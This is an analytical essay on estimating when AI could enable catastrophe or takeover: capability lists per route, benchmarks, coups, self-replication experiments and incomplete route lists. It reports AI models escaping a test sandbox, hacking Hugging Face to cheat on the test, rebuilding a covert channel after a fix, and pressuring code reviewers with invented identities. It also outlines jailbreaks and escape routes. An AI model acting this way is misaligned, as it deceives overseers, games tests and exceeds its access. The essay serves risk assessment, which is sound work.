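Models needed less direction in an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. According to CSIS, models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. People had supplied the task, but the models carried out much of the attack on their own. They apparently also chose the target, which people had done in the espionage campaign.

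### Whether the AI needs goals of its own

Carlsmith's model of existential risk is about AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The last two properties together are often called agency. A catastrophe may well need agency, but a person could supply it instead of the AI. People already want power, make long-term plans and understand how institutions work. Once AI can do the specialised work that has so far been beyond them, a person who directs it could cause a catastrophe even if the AI has no aims of its own.

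If this is right, long-term planning might be the capability that sets the date of an autonomous takeover without delaying a catastrophe that a person directs. An assessor who finds that a model cannot pursue a strategy over many months has learned something about the risk of a takeover but very little about the risk of a person using the model to cause a catastrophe.

The argument only moves agency from the AI to the person, so the two together still need it. This doesn't delay the danger date, because people already have agency. Who supplies the agency does affect prevention, since police, courts and access controls can stop a person, whereas an AI with dangerous goals of its own also calls for technical remedies.

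A better reply is that a person can supply an AI's aim more easily than do all of its planning. In the espionage campaign, Claude broke large jobs into smaller ones, adapted to what it found and kept track of operations over several days. People could not have directed each step at the speed of the attack, which reached several operations per second. An AI that could not plan at all would have been much less useful to the attackers.

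### The limits people bring

A person also faces problems that an AI acting alone might not, such as getting the AI to help. Members of the espionage group told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and gave it tasks that looked harmless individually. This worked until the sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them.

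Safeguards like these slow attackers down but don't stop every attempt. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it tested. An expert took ten minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. An attacker can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose safeguards are easy to remove. In late 2025 these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on closed models might therefore delay the date for such an attacker by several months.

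People also make mistakes, and AI can make those mistakes worse. Some novices in the laboratory trial acted on incorrect advice, probably because they did not know enough to question it. A person who checks every result reduces this danger but slows the work.

Few people want to kill on a large scale, and those who do may lack materials or fear arrest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the wet-lab trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase in risk suggests that they expect barriers other than skill to prevent many outbreaks.

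Larger projects also have to deal with dissent. Anyone whose help a plot needs can refuse, do the job badly or report the plot. This has always limited what a small group can do, but AI could weaken the limit by making other people's help unnecessary.

### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can withdraw their cooperation. A small group that already holds authority could replace those people with AI. Such a coup falls between ordinary misuse and autonomous takeover, because the leaders supply the aim, the legal position and the access, but the AI has to do the work of a great many people.

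| What is needed | Misuse by one person | AI-enabled coup | Autonomous takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim and the decision to act | The person | The leaders | The AI |
| Authority and access | Whatever the person has | The leaders' positions | The AI has to gain them |
| Physical work | The person | Robots, autonomous weapons and any loyal staff | Machines or people the AI can control or recruit |
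| Cooperation on a large scale | Often unnecessary | AI replaces much of it | The AI replaces it or wins it |

Forethought identifies three developments that would raise the risk of a coup. First, leaders could deploy AI workers and soldiers loyal to them personally. Second, they could build AI with secret loyalties. For example, an AI company's chief executive might replace employees with obedient systems, order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and wait until the armed forces adopted it. Third, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. Plotters might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

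This kind of misuse requires very capable AI. Forethought considers systems that outperform top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including systems that can control robot soldiers. In April 2025, it described these as far beyond the AI of the time. AI hacking capabilities have advanced quickly since then, as the Hugging Face intrusion shows, but a coup that relies on robot soldiers also cannot happen until someone builds and deploys them. The leaders' authority removes other requirements. An AI that the government has put in charge of weapons does not have to break into them, and one with powerful protectors has less need to hide.

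Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that developers share their most capable systems with more than one institution. Both measures would restore some of the need for cooperation that coup leaders used to face. Forethought also points out that coup leaders might be wrong about whether their AI is loyal to them. An AI with hidden goals could help them take power and then take it from them, using access that people gave it and that it could not have gained by itself.

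### When an AI recruits the help it lacks

In a case of misuse, the AI has human help from the start, but an AI acting on its own has to obtain that help, which takes abilities too. To hire someone, it needs money, a way to pay, the skill to explain the job, and either an honest reason or a convincing false one.

Models had made progress on the financial part by 2025. UK AISI's tests of self-replication include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified, so the results may overstate what the models could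 do against real banks and companies.

An AI could hide the purpose of the work from human contractors by dividing it into pieces that each look legitimate, which is how the espionage group misled Claude about its attack. This may be harder if the AI needs a laboratory. Untrained people with AI advice seldom completed the work in the laboratory trial, so the AI would do better to hire trained staff, but they are more likely to realise what they are making.

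An AI could instead use persuasion to recruit someone who shares its aim or is willing to serve it. That person might contribute judgement, a legal identity and access as well as labour, so the AI would need little more than it does when a person misuses it. Strong persuasion could therefore make up for several missing capabilities, depending on how far one skill can replace another. But recruits could make mistakes, refuse or expose the plan, as any accomplice could, and the AI would have to manage them without meeting them in person.

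Other AI systems carry less of that risk. Extra copies of a model add speed and numbers, though they share its weaknesses. A specialised model or tool can add a skill that the first model lacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the software around a model can also unlock help that the model would otherwise withhold. AI systems may not need a human to organise their cooperation. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training at OpenAI used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the agents rebuilt their communication channel, and they later used it in the intrusion. An assessor who tested each model separately could have missed what they could do together.

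## List what each takeover route needs and test each item

With the outcome and the actor fixed, an assessor can list the capabilities that each route needs. Many such lists go back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, in which Shevlane and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities in 2023:

- cyber-offence: finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems without getting caught
- deception: making people believe false things and keeping the story consistent
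- persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise would not
- political strategy: gaining and using influence where many parties are involved
- weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones
- long-horizon planning: carrying out plans with many dependent steps and adapting them when something goes wrong
- AI development: building new AI systems or making existing ones more capable
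- situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and whether people are training, testing or using it
- self-proliferation: escaping its local environment, earning money, buying computing power and running many other AI systems

Shevlane and colleagues chose these nine capabilities for their relevance to extreme harm of any kind, including disasters that kill tens of thousands of people, and did not present them as the requirements for a takeover. They called the list non-exhaustive, and it leaves out skills that almost any plan would use, such as understanding text. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of the nine, but left the question of which combinations would be most dangerous to later research. The list therefore supplies possible inputs to a fault tree, but not the gates that would show which capabilities are needed together and which are alternatives.

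Other lists name different capabilities. *SysAdmin* cites a list of five for loss of control: agency, deception, situational awareness, autonomous replication and adaptation, and AI research. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) has three: autonomy, cyber-offence, and skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. It treats evading monitoring as a separate factor. Neither list includes persuasion, and only the first includes self-replication. If all these lists describe what the same outcome requires, they cannot all be complete.

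### Four takeover scenarios

TakeOverBench, a website launched in January 2026, is an attempt to supply the missing combinations. The Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, which campaigns for a temporary pause in training the most powerful AI systems, wrote four takeover scenarios for the site and linked each to the capabilities it would require.

Takeover using weapons of mass destruction needs seven capabilities, and takeover by persuasion needs six. Both need situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. Takeover by collusion among AI systems in powerful positions needs long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. Takeover by self-improvement needs only AI development.

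Putting these lists into the formula gives:

danger date = the earliest of
- the date for AI development
- the latest date among the three collusion capabilities
- the latest date among the six persuasion capabilities
- the latest date among the seven weapons capabilities

Suppose, with invented dates, that AI development arrives in 2028, political strategy in 2032 and self-proliferation in 2035. The self-improvement route then opens in 2028, collusion no earlier than 2032, and the other two routes no earlier than 2035. The danger date is 2028, when the first route opens, and it would still be 2028 if self-proliferation never arrived. The danger date can never be later than the date for AI development, because self-improvement needs only that capability. A route with a longer list can make the danger date earlier only if every capability on its list arrives before AI development.

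The result therefore depends heavily on whether the one-item list is right. TakeOverBench describes that scenario as repeated self-improvement that leads to autonomy, resources and influence. The AI still needs those other abilities, but it gains them along the way. An assessor should either put them on the list or add the time it would take to gain them. If that took two years, the route in the example would open in 2030. The same reasoning would also shorten the other lists, because an AI that can improve itself might teach itself to hack. Dates for different routes are comparable only if every list covers the same thing, either what the AI must have at the start or everything it must have by the end.

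Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory has himself raised the objection that progress might stop well short of superintelligence, because building AI takes algorithms, computing power and data, and self-improvement works only on the algorithms. If that is right, the route also needs a way to get more computing power and data, which could bring back hacking, money or human help as requirements. People disagree about whether skill at AI research would be enough by itself.

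The sources for TakeOverBench's scenarios don't establish which capabilities each takeover route needs. The sources for *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* include Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign and a news report of Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world. Neither shows whether an AI that takes power by persuasion would also have to copy itself.

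### The benchmarks behind the lists

TakeOverBench tracks each capability with a public benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* showed these results in April 2026:

| Capability | Benchmark | Best score | Months without an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |
| Chemical weapons development | ChemBench | 66% | 13 |
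| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | 4 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
| Cyber-offence | CyBench | 55% | 6 |
| Biological weapons development | Virology Capability Test | 48% | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR Horizon Benchmark | 12% | 4 |

The table's nine rows differ from the original nine capabilities because the site splits weapons acquisition in two and has no benchmark for deception. Some of the benchmarks are also indirect. ForecastBench, for example, tests how well a model predicts events, which Shevlane and colleagues gave as one sign of political skill. But a model that can predict how a negotiation will end may be unable to change the result.

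Three of the scores were more than a year old. The best self-proliferation result was from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may have done much better without anyone entering their scores. The site also projects each trend from the latest record, so if the record is out of date, the projection is too.

For most of the benchmarks, 100 per cent means a perfect score on the test, not the level of ability a takeover needs. The planning score does have a threshold built in, but the percentage depends heavily on where that threshold is set. At first, 100 per cent meant that a model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 8 hours. TakeOverBench's makers raised the mark to 40 hours after it emerged that METR thought 8 hours was too little for a takeover. The score of 12 per cent therefore corresponds to tasks of about 4.8 hours, and would have been 60 per cent on the old scale.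 The 40-hour figure is an initial guess at a warning level, and the makers acknowledge that nobody knows exactly where the dangerous levels lie.

### A test for each item

A capability belongs in an AND gate only if the route fails without it. We can test this by removing the capability from one route, keeping everything else the same, including the AI's other skills and its access, and asking whether the route still works. If it fails, we ask how much of the capability would make it work again. If it still works, we ask how much time, money or risk of discovery the capability's absence adds.

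Consider the weapons route, and suppose the AI runs in its developer's data centre, has internet access and is acting without human accomplices.

Without **persuasion**, the AI could still pay people for ordinary work and break into systems. It would need more money and might move more slowly, but the route still seems possible. The AI does have to communicate well enough to hire a contractor, but that is a much lower standard than Shevlane and colleagues' description of persuasion. A takeover through persuasion requires the capability by definition, and at a far higher level. CSIS points out that AI can produce propaganda in bulk, but that political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms.

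Persuading one person is a smaller task, and models have tried it on real people. 吕 (2026), in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, describes a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation that began in July 2026. UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety classifiers. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the human reviewers, invented several identities and pressed the reviewers to approve the code, until one of them spotted it and refused. The attempt failed, but an AI can approach many people and needs only one to agree.

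**Self-proliferation.** If the AI cannot copy itself elsewhere, its developer can shut it down by switching off one set of machines, unless it wins before anyone notices or prevents the shutdown in some other way. Some writers therefore regard copying as a crucial step in almost any takeover by an AI of roughly human ability. The AI doesn't need to copy itself if people have already installed it in many places, as in TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, which does not list self-proliferation. So self-proliferation is necessary when the AI starts out confined to machines that people can and would switch off, but may be unnecessary otherwise.

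**Situational awareness.** An AI that cannot tell a test from real use would probably reveal its plans in a test. A route that depends on secrecy needs at least enough awareness to avoid this, unless nobody is testing the AI or would act on the results. It is less clear that models have this awareness than the score of 85 per cent suggests. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence on systems up to mid-2025 leaned slightly against it, because a model can do well on benchmarks of self-knowledge by repeating what it has memorised. They also found that this verdict depended unusually heavily on how strictly they scored the studies. The 85 per cent came from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, but the objection still applies because it concerns the type of test.

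**Long-horizon planning.** Removing long-horizon planning would probably set this route back the most, because no human is there to keep months of work directed at one aim. Written notes can replace some of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports an experiment in which small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Success at one set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Notes may work less well for a strategy that people are trying to defeat, because the situation they describe keeps changing.

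Testing capabilities one at a time misses requirements that either of two capabilities could meet. Suppose an AI could get into a weapons system either by hacking it or by persuading an operator. Removing only one of these capabilities leaves the route open, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both blocks the route. The assessor should therefore also remove capabilities in pairs, and enter "hacking or persuasion" as a single requirement with its own OR gate. That requirement is met as soon as the AI has either skill.

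### Self-replication in parts

One item on the list can contain several skills that develop at different times. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from UK AISI, divides self-replication into four areas: getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting a copy running on a new machine, and keeping it running. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

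In the summer of 2025, the leading models that UK AISI tested were better at obtaining resources than at copying themselves onto new compute or persisting there, so marking self-replication as present or absent would have been misleading. RepliBench, a self-replication benchmark, scored the tasks separately, so its results could not show whether a model could do them in sequence.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested a large part of the sequence. Models had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and leave a working copy of an AI model on it. Excluding the attempts that models refused, the success rates were:

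| Release | Claude Opus | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 / August 2025 | 6% (Opus 4) | 0% (GPT-5) |
| November 2025 | 16% (Opus 4.5) | 0% (GPT-5.1) |
| February 2026 / March 2026 | 81% (Opus 4.6) | 33% (GPT-5.4) |

Freely downloadable models could do it too. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. In a longer trial it spread across three more machines on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

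A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of attempts but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. The biggest loss came when it handed the copying over to a second agent, so hacking was not its weakest link.

The experiment left some components untested. The targets were easy, and a model that exploited the one flaw met no further defences. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. The experiment therefore does not show that a leading model could steal its own weights from its developer, which would depend on the developer's security as well as the model's skill.

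Anthropic's October 2026 study tested whether models small enough for household devices could spread. The small models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. Of the open-weight models tested, only the larger GLM-5.2 completed it, reaching all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Anthropic estimated that small models could match it by the end of 2026. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the models to spread and left the target machines without passwords. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) also notes that the tests omitted some security steps.

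Kurtzer's objection counts against the claim that such models could spread widely today, but not against the finding that models can now link steps they could previously do only one at a time. Researchers can reasonably tell a model to spread when testing whether it is able to, but the results don't show whether it would spread unprompted.

Developers have given self-replication less weight in their release decisions. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases. An assessor can therefore no longer assume that a company's thresholds cover self-replication, though these changes do not show that a takeover could happen without it.

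### What an AI would need in order to try

Joseph Carlsmith has set out the conditions under which an AI would rationally attempt a takeover. Most of them concern what the AI wants and how it makes decisions, which lists of capabilities leave out.

The first group concerns agency. The AI must be able to make and compare plans, and those plans must drive its behaviour, because a model may be able to write an excellent plan without acting on it. It must be consistent enough to finish what it starts. It must also consider a plan for takeover, which requires some understanding of the world and of its own situation.

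The AI's goals must also meet two conditions. It must want to bring about some outcome in the world, and it must care about this over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and help achieve it. An AI that wants only to deliver coffee in the next five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes longer than that.

Finally, the AI must prefer its best takeover plan to its best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith divides this into five factors:

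- how satisfied it would be without a takeover
- how much it values the world it would control afterwards
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way
- how likely it thinks success is
- how much it dislikes the prospect of trying and failing

Shulman's inequality already includes the chance of success and the value of each result. Carlsmith adds the AI's objections to the means of taking over, which affect how much a missing capability matters. Suppose an AI strongly objects to killing. If it has many ways to take over, it can probably find one that doesn't involve killing. But if it only has the skills for the weapons route, it may decide not to try, even though that route is open.

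Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies on a very powerful AI that can take over easily and in many ways. A weaker AI would have fewer routes and worse odds, so it is much less clear that trying would be rational. A takeover route may therefore become possible well before an AI has a good reason to try it.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics object that takeover stories rely on several steps, each very hard. An AI would first have to speed up science, yet the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without obviously speeding up progress. It would have to build new weapons, which takes factories, materials and repeated testing as well as intelligence. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. The AI would also have to lead large numbers of people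 without the personal presence of past conquerors, and governments could freeze its money.

One reply is that AI systems could think and communicate much faster than people, so a community of them doing research might build up ideas much faster too. This is reasonable for ideas but less convincing for factories and laboratory tests, where much of the delay is physical. A stronger reply is that few of these steps apply to every route. An AI that takes control of existing weapons does not have to invent any, and one that people have put in charge of important institutions may not need to inspire a following. The objection is strongest against scenarios in which an AI quickly builds a new kind of weapon in secret.

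An assessor can also make any plan look hopeless by repeatedly dividing skills into smaller ones and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent. If a plan has ten steps and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has a chance of about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten steps depend on one ability, and the AI has a 50 per cent chance of having it, the plan could have a chance of nearly 50 per cent.

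Success rates on long chains of steps can also rise abruptly. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones in each attempt. If the milestones had been independent and equally difficult, a 70 per cent success rate on each would have given an overall success rate of about 6 per cent, and 97 per cent on each would have given about 80 per cent. Those totals are close to the results for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, released nine months apart. The real milestones were not equally difficult, but the example shows how a plan that nearly always fails can soon succeed most of the time.

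### Useful skills and missing levels

Writers often list a skill because it would help, then treat it as something the AI must have. Uuk and colleagues selected properties that threat models identify as necessary for loss of control, but they describe persuasion as "a generally useful skill". Counting persuasion as a requirement could make the computed date of catastrophe too late.

Each entry also needs to specify a level of capability. "Persuasion" could mean getting one tired reviewer to approve a change or winning a national election, and AI could reach those two levels years apart. Researchers disagree even about the general level required. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers associate loss of control with superintelligence, while Stuart Russell's definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

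Some proposals do specify the capability they mean. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a set of tripwires, or capabilities that should trigger precautions. One is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon, which specifies who receives the help and what they can then do. Agreeing on a separate threshold for each capability might still not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

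For the weapons route, a usable entry on planning ability might read: "The model can complete projects that take a skilled person 40 hours, at least half the time, without human direction and while defenders respond. A human accomplice could do this instead." The 40-hour threshold may be wrong, but a test could show whether a model has reached it.

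## Check whether the list misses routes

A list of routes includes only those its authors thought of. A missed route can make the true danger date earlier than the date computed from the list, but never later. An AI that plans better than the authors might find a route that doesn't require the skills it lacks.

Checking for missing routes matters most when someone uses the list to reassure people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk on that route, but that a claim about overall risk also requires checking the other routes.

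### Cognitive uncontainability

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. For example, a novice can't imagine everything a top chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and knock over the board.

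An agent that is less competent than a human overall might still surprise people by searching among options that humans handle badly, according to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a longer version of the same entry. The problem could therefore arise well before superintelligence.

In the strong form, the agent relies on facts people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it. Arbital's example is someone from the 11th century who looks at a sketch of an air conditioner and, not knowing the physics, has no reason to think it could cool a house. Outside review of a list may not help here, because a reviewer who came across the missing route might dismiss it.

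The chance that the list misses a route depends on the domain. The related entry *Strong uncontainability* gives human psychology as an example of a rich, partly unknown domain where discoveries have often been surprising. Chemistry is much better understood, and even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. In tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategies can always draw, however clever the opponent is.

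Restricting an AI's access makes its situation more like tic-tac-toe, so a short list of routes becomes more believable. But no computer is a completely closed domain, because it is part of the physical world and people read its output. *Strong uncontainability* discusses how confident anyone could be of having contained an AI in a sandbox with no rich output channels, and leaves open whether that confidence should be nearer 20 or 80 per cent.

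### The chess argument

Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict all its moves could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict them all, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would play well. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, describes the general pattern that as a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next action and more sure of the outcome.

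The entry illustrates this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, which picks its move at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible next moves. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both, but you expect to do far better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you suspect the move has an advantage you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue makes you expect to win sooner.

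Your belief about who will win therefore contains information that isn't in your list of likely moves. Similarly, an assessor could judge every listed takeover route unlikely to work and still have good reason to expect a strong planner to succeed.

That expectation is also easier to justify in chess than in a takeover. The sides start equal, both can see the whole board, and past games show how strong a program is. Even a grandmaster would lose to a competent amateur after giving up enough pieces. An AI that starts without money, machines or legal authority has a handicap too, and we have no past takeovers from which to judge how much skill it would need to overcome that handicap.

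### *AGI Ruin* and disjunctive ruin

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He describes one route to extinction, in which an AI with internet access gets an unwitting person to help it build self-replicating nanotechnology. He calls this a lower bound because he thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could do at least that well. The example is a lower bound only if it would work. If it wouldn't, for instance because the nanotechnology is infeasible, his general claim could still be true, but it would have to rest on the general argument about intelligence.

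He also lists several levels of ability at which an AI with the wrong goals would be fatal:

- It can build a nanosystem and has permission to do so.
- It can build a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble the ingredients.
- It can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on machines it hacks.
- It can manipulate people as if they were machinery and has any two-way channel to them.
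- It can improve itself enough to meet the second or fourth description.

Any one item on this list would be enough, but most of them require several conditions to hold together. Proving that nanotechnology was infeasible would remove the first two items but leave the third and fourth. Yudkowsky ends the list with "etcetera", so he doesn't present it as complete.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for an AI capable of science and engineering to outperform humans quickly.

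Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) uses "disjunctive" differently in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 per cent because so many things have to go right to avoid it. The world needs a workable strategy for deploying AI, researchers have to solve the technical problems in time, and the organisations that build AGI first have to behave well. He accepts that success at one makes success at the others more likely, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the chance of survival.

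His essay therefore isn't evidence that a list of attack routes is incomplete. A commenter, titotal, objected that the essay's premises don't include the claim that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that human reasoning is poor enough for an early AGI to surpass. He cited Go, where a professional last beat a leading AI only about a year after an AI first beat a professional. Like chess, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

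### What limits any planner

Physical limits apply to every route, including those nobody has listed, so an assessor can use them to argue about all routes at once. For example, any direct attack that causes extinction has to reach isolated communities, whatever weapon it uses. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that even unlimited thinking would not give an agent unlimited skill in the world, because some things, including the behaviour of the human brain, can be predicted only up to a point. But known physics does not rule out pandemics, cyberattacks or coups, so an assessor has to rely mostly on tighter limits on time, money, materials and the chance of going unnoticed.

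A planner also needs feedback. *Contra EY*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, questions whether an AGI could destroy humanity without trial and error. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play. Each game gave it a definite result, and losing had almost no consequences. A takeover can't be practiced that accurately, and people might notice a failed attempt. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about drastic action by AI developers, who would not get a thousand failed tries because people would notice.

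An AI might need fewer trials than people if it made fewer errors in reasoning or learned more from each attempt. It could also practise parts of a plan during ordinary work. Hacking particularly suits this kind of practice, because an attacker often learns within seconds, and in private, whether an attack has worked. No list of known weaknesses could have included the one that OpenAI's models used to escape their test before the Hugging Face intrusion. Feedback on political and biological plans is slower, so an untested route is less likely to work there.

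Another reply is that anyone can raise the possibility of unknown routes against any safety claim, even one about a pocket calculator. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy relates the unpredictability of AI to results such as Rice's theorem. Under that theorem, no procedure can decide for every program, harmless or dangerous, whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. But an assessor only has to set limits on what one system can do in one setting, which is sometimes possible.

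The objection requires a reason to think this particular system can find routes its assessors can't. That reason is strong for a system that plans much better than they do, has wide access and can work unobserved for months, and weak for a system with none of these advantages. The hard cases are systems that outperform experts in some fields and make elementary mistakes in others.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

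In October 2026, AI systems did something most experts had thought impossible. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its n variables to true or false. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

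OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2 to the power of n × (log log n) / √(log n), ignoring constants. The fraction multiplying n approaches zero as n grows, so for any positive c the algorithm runs faster than 2^(cn) once n is large enough. OpenAI also published a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic later released its own refutation.

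Experts had believed ETH largely because nobody had managed to refute it. Two years earlier, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch had written a note, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He called the hypothesis widely believed, citing the many people who had worked on the problem without success and his own opinion. The note also covered two similar assumptions, about finding three numbers that sum to zero and finding shortest paths through a network. AI refuted those at about the same time. A fourth conjecture he favoured, the unique games conjecture, turned out to be true.

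An assessor who says "we looked and found no other routes", as Anthropic in effect did, is also relying on a failed search, usually a much less thorough one. Failed searches by people are weak evidence about what a different kind of searcher will find. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. His prediction about computer scientists held for ten years.

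Expectations can also discourage people from searching. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry by using existing mathematical tools in a new setting. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that belief in the conjecture had probably limited human progress. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that a reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling because people spend less time on the problem. A missing takeover route might similarly combine familiar steps that everyone assumed wouldn't work together. Assessors should therefore record which routes they investigated and which they dismissed without much thought.

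A list of possible outcomes sometimes omits the one that happens. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls what he expected after OpenAI found a faster way to multiply matrices, with an exponent of 2.25. He thought either someone would improve on it, or nobody would for a while and he would begin to suspect that it was optimal. About a month later, OpenAI proved that it was optimal, a possibility that had never occurred to him.

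Results in mathematics are still weak evidence about what an AI could do in the world, because a computer can check a proof exactly. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI behind OpenAI's large release of results in October solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. The failures used little more than computing time, and proof checking could separate them from the successes. An AI with ten takeover plans, only one of which would work, could not check them that way before choosing one.

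Exact checking also helps train models. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, suits mathematics because answers are clearly right or wrong. OpenAI describes mathematics as a particularly clear testbed for reasoning, for much the same reason. Models may therefore improve faster at mathematics than at politics or military strategy.

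The ETH algorithm is also useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that it is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it will never beat the methods people already use. An unlisted route to catastrophe could likewise exist in principle but need more resources than anyone has.

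Many results that had relied on ETH to show that other problems were hard lost that support, but those problems may still be hard. Similarly, finding a missing route would undermine a safety case based on the list, but it wouldn't show that any AI could follow the route soon.

### A coverage check

Assessors can get some idea of how many routes they have missed by asking two teams to make lists independently. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate animal populations.

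Suppose one team lists 12 routes, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the routes there are, its 10 routes imply a total of 15:

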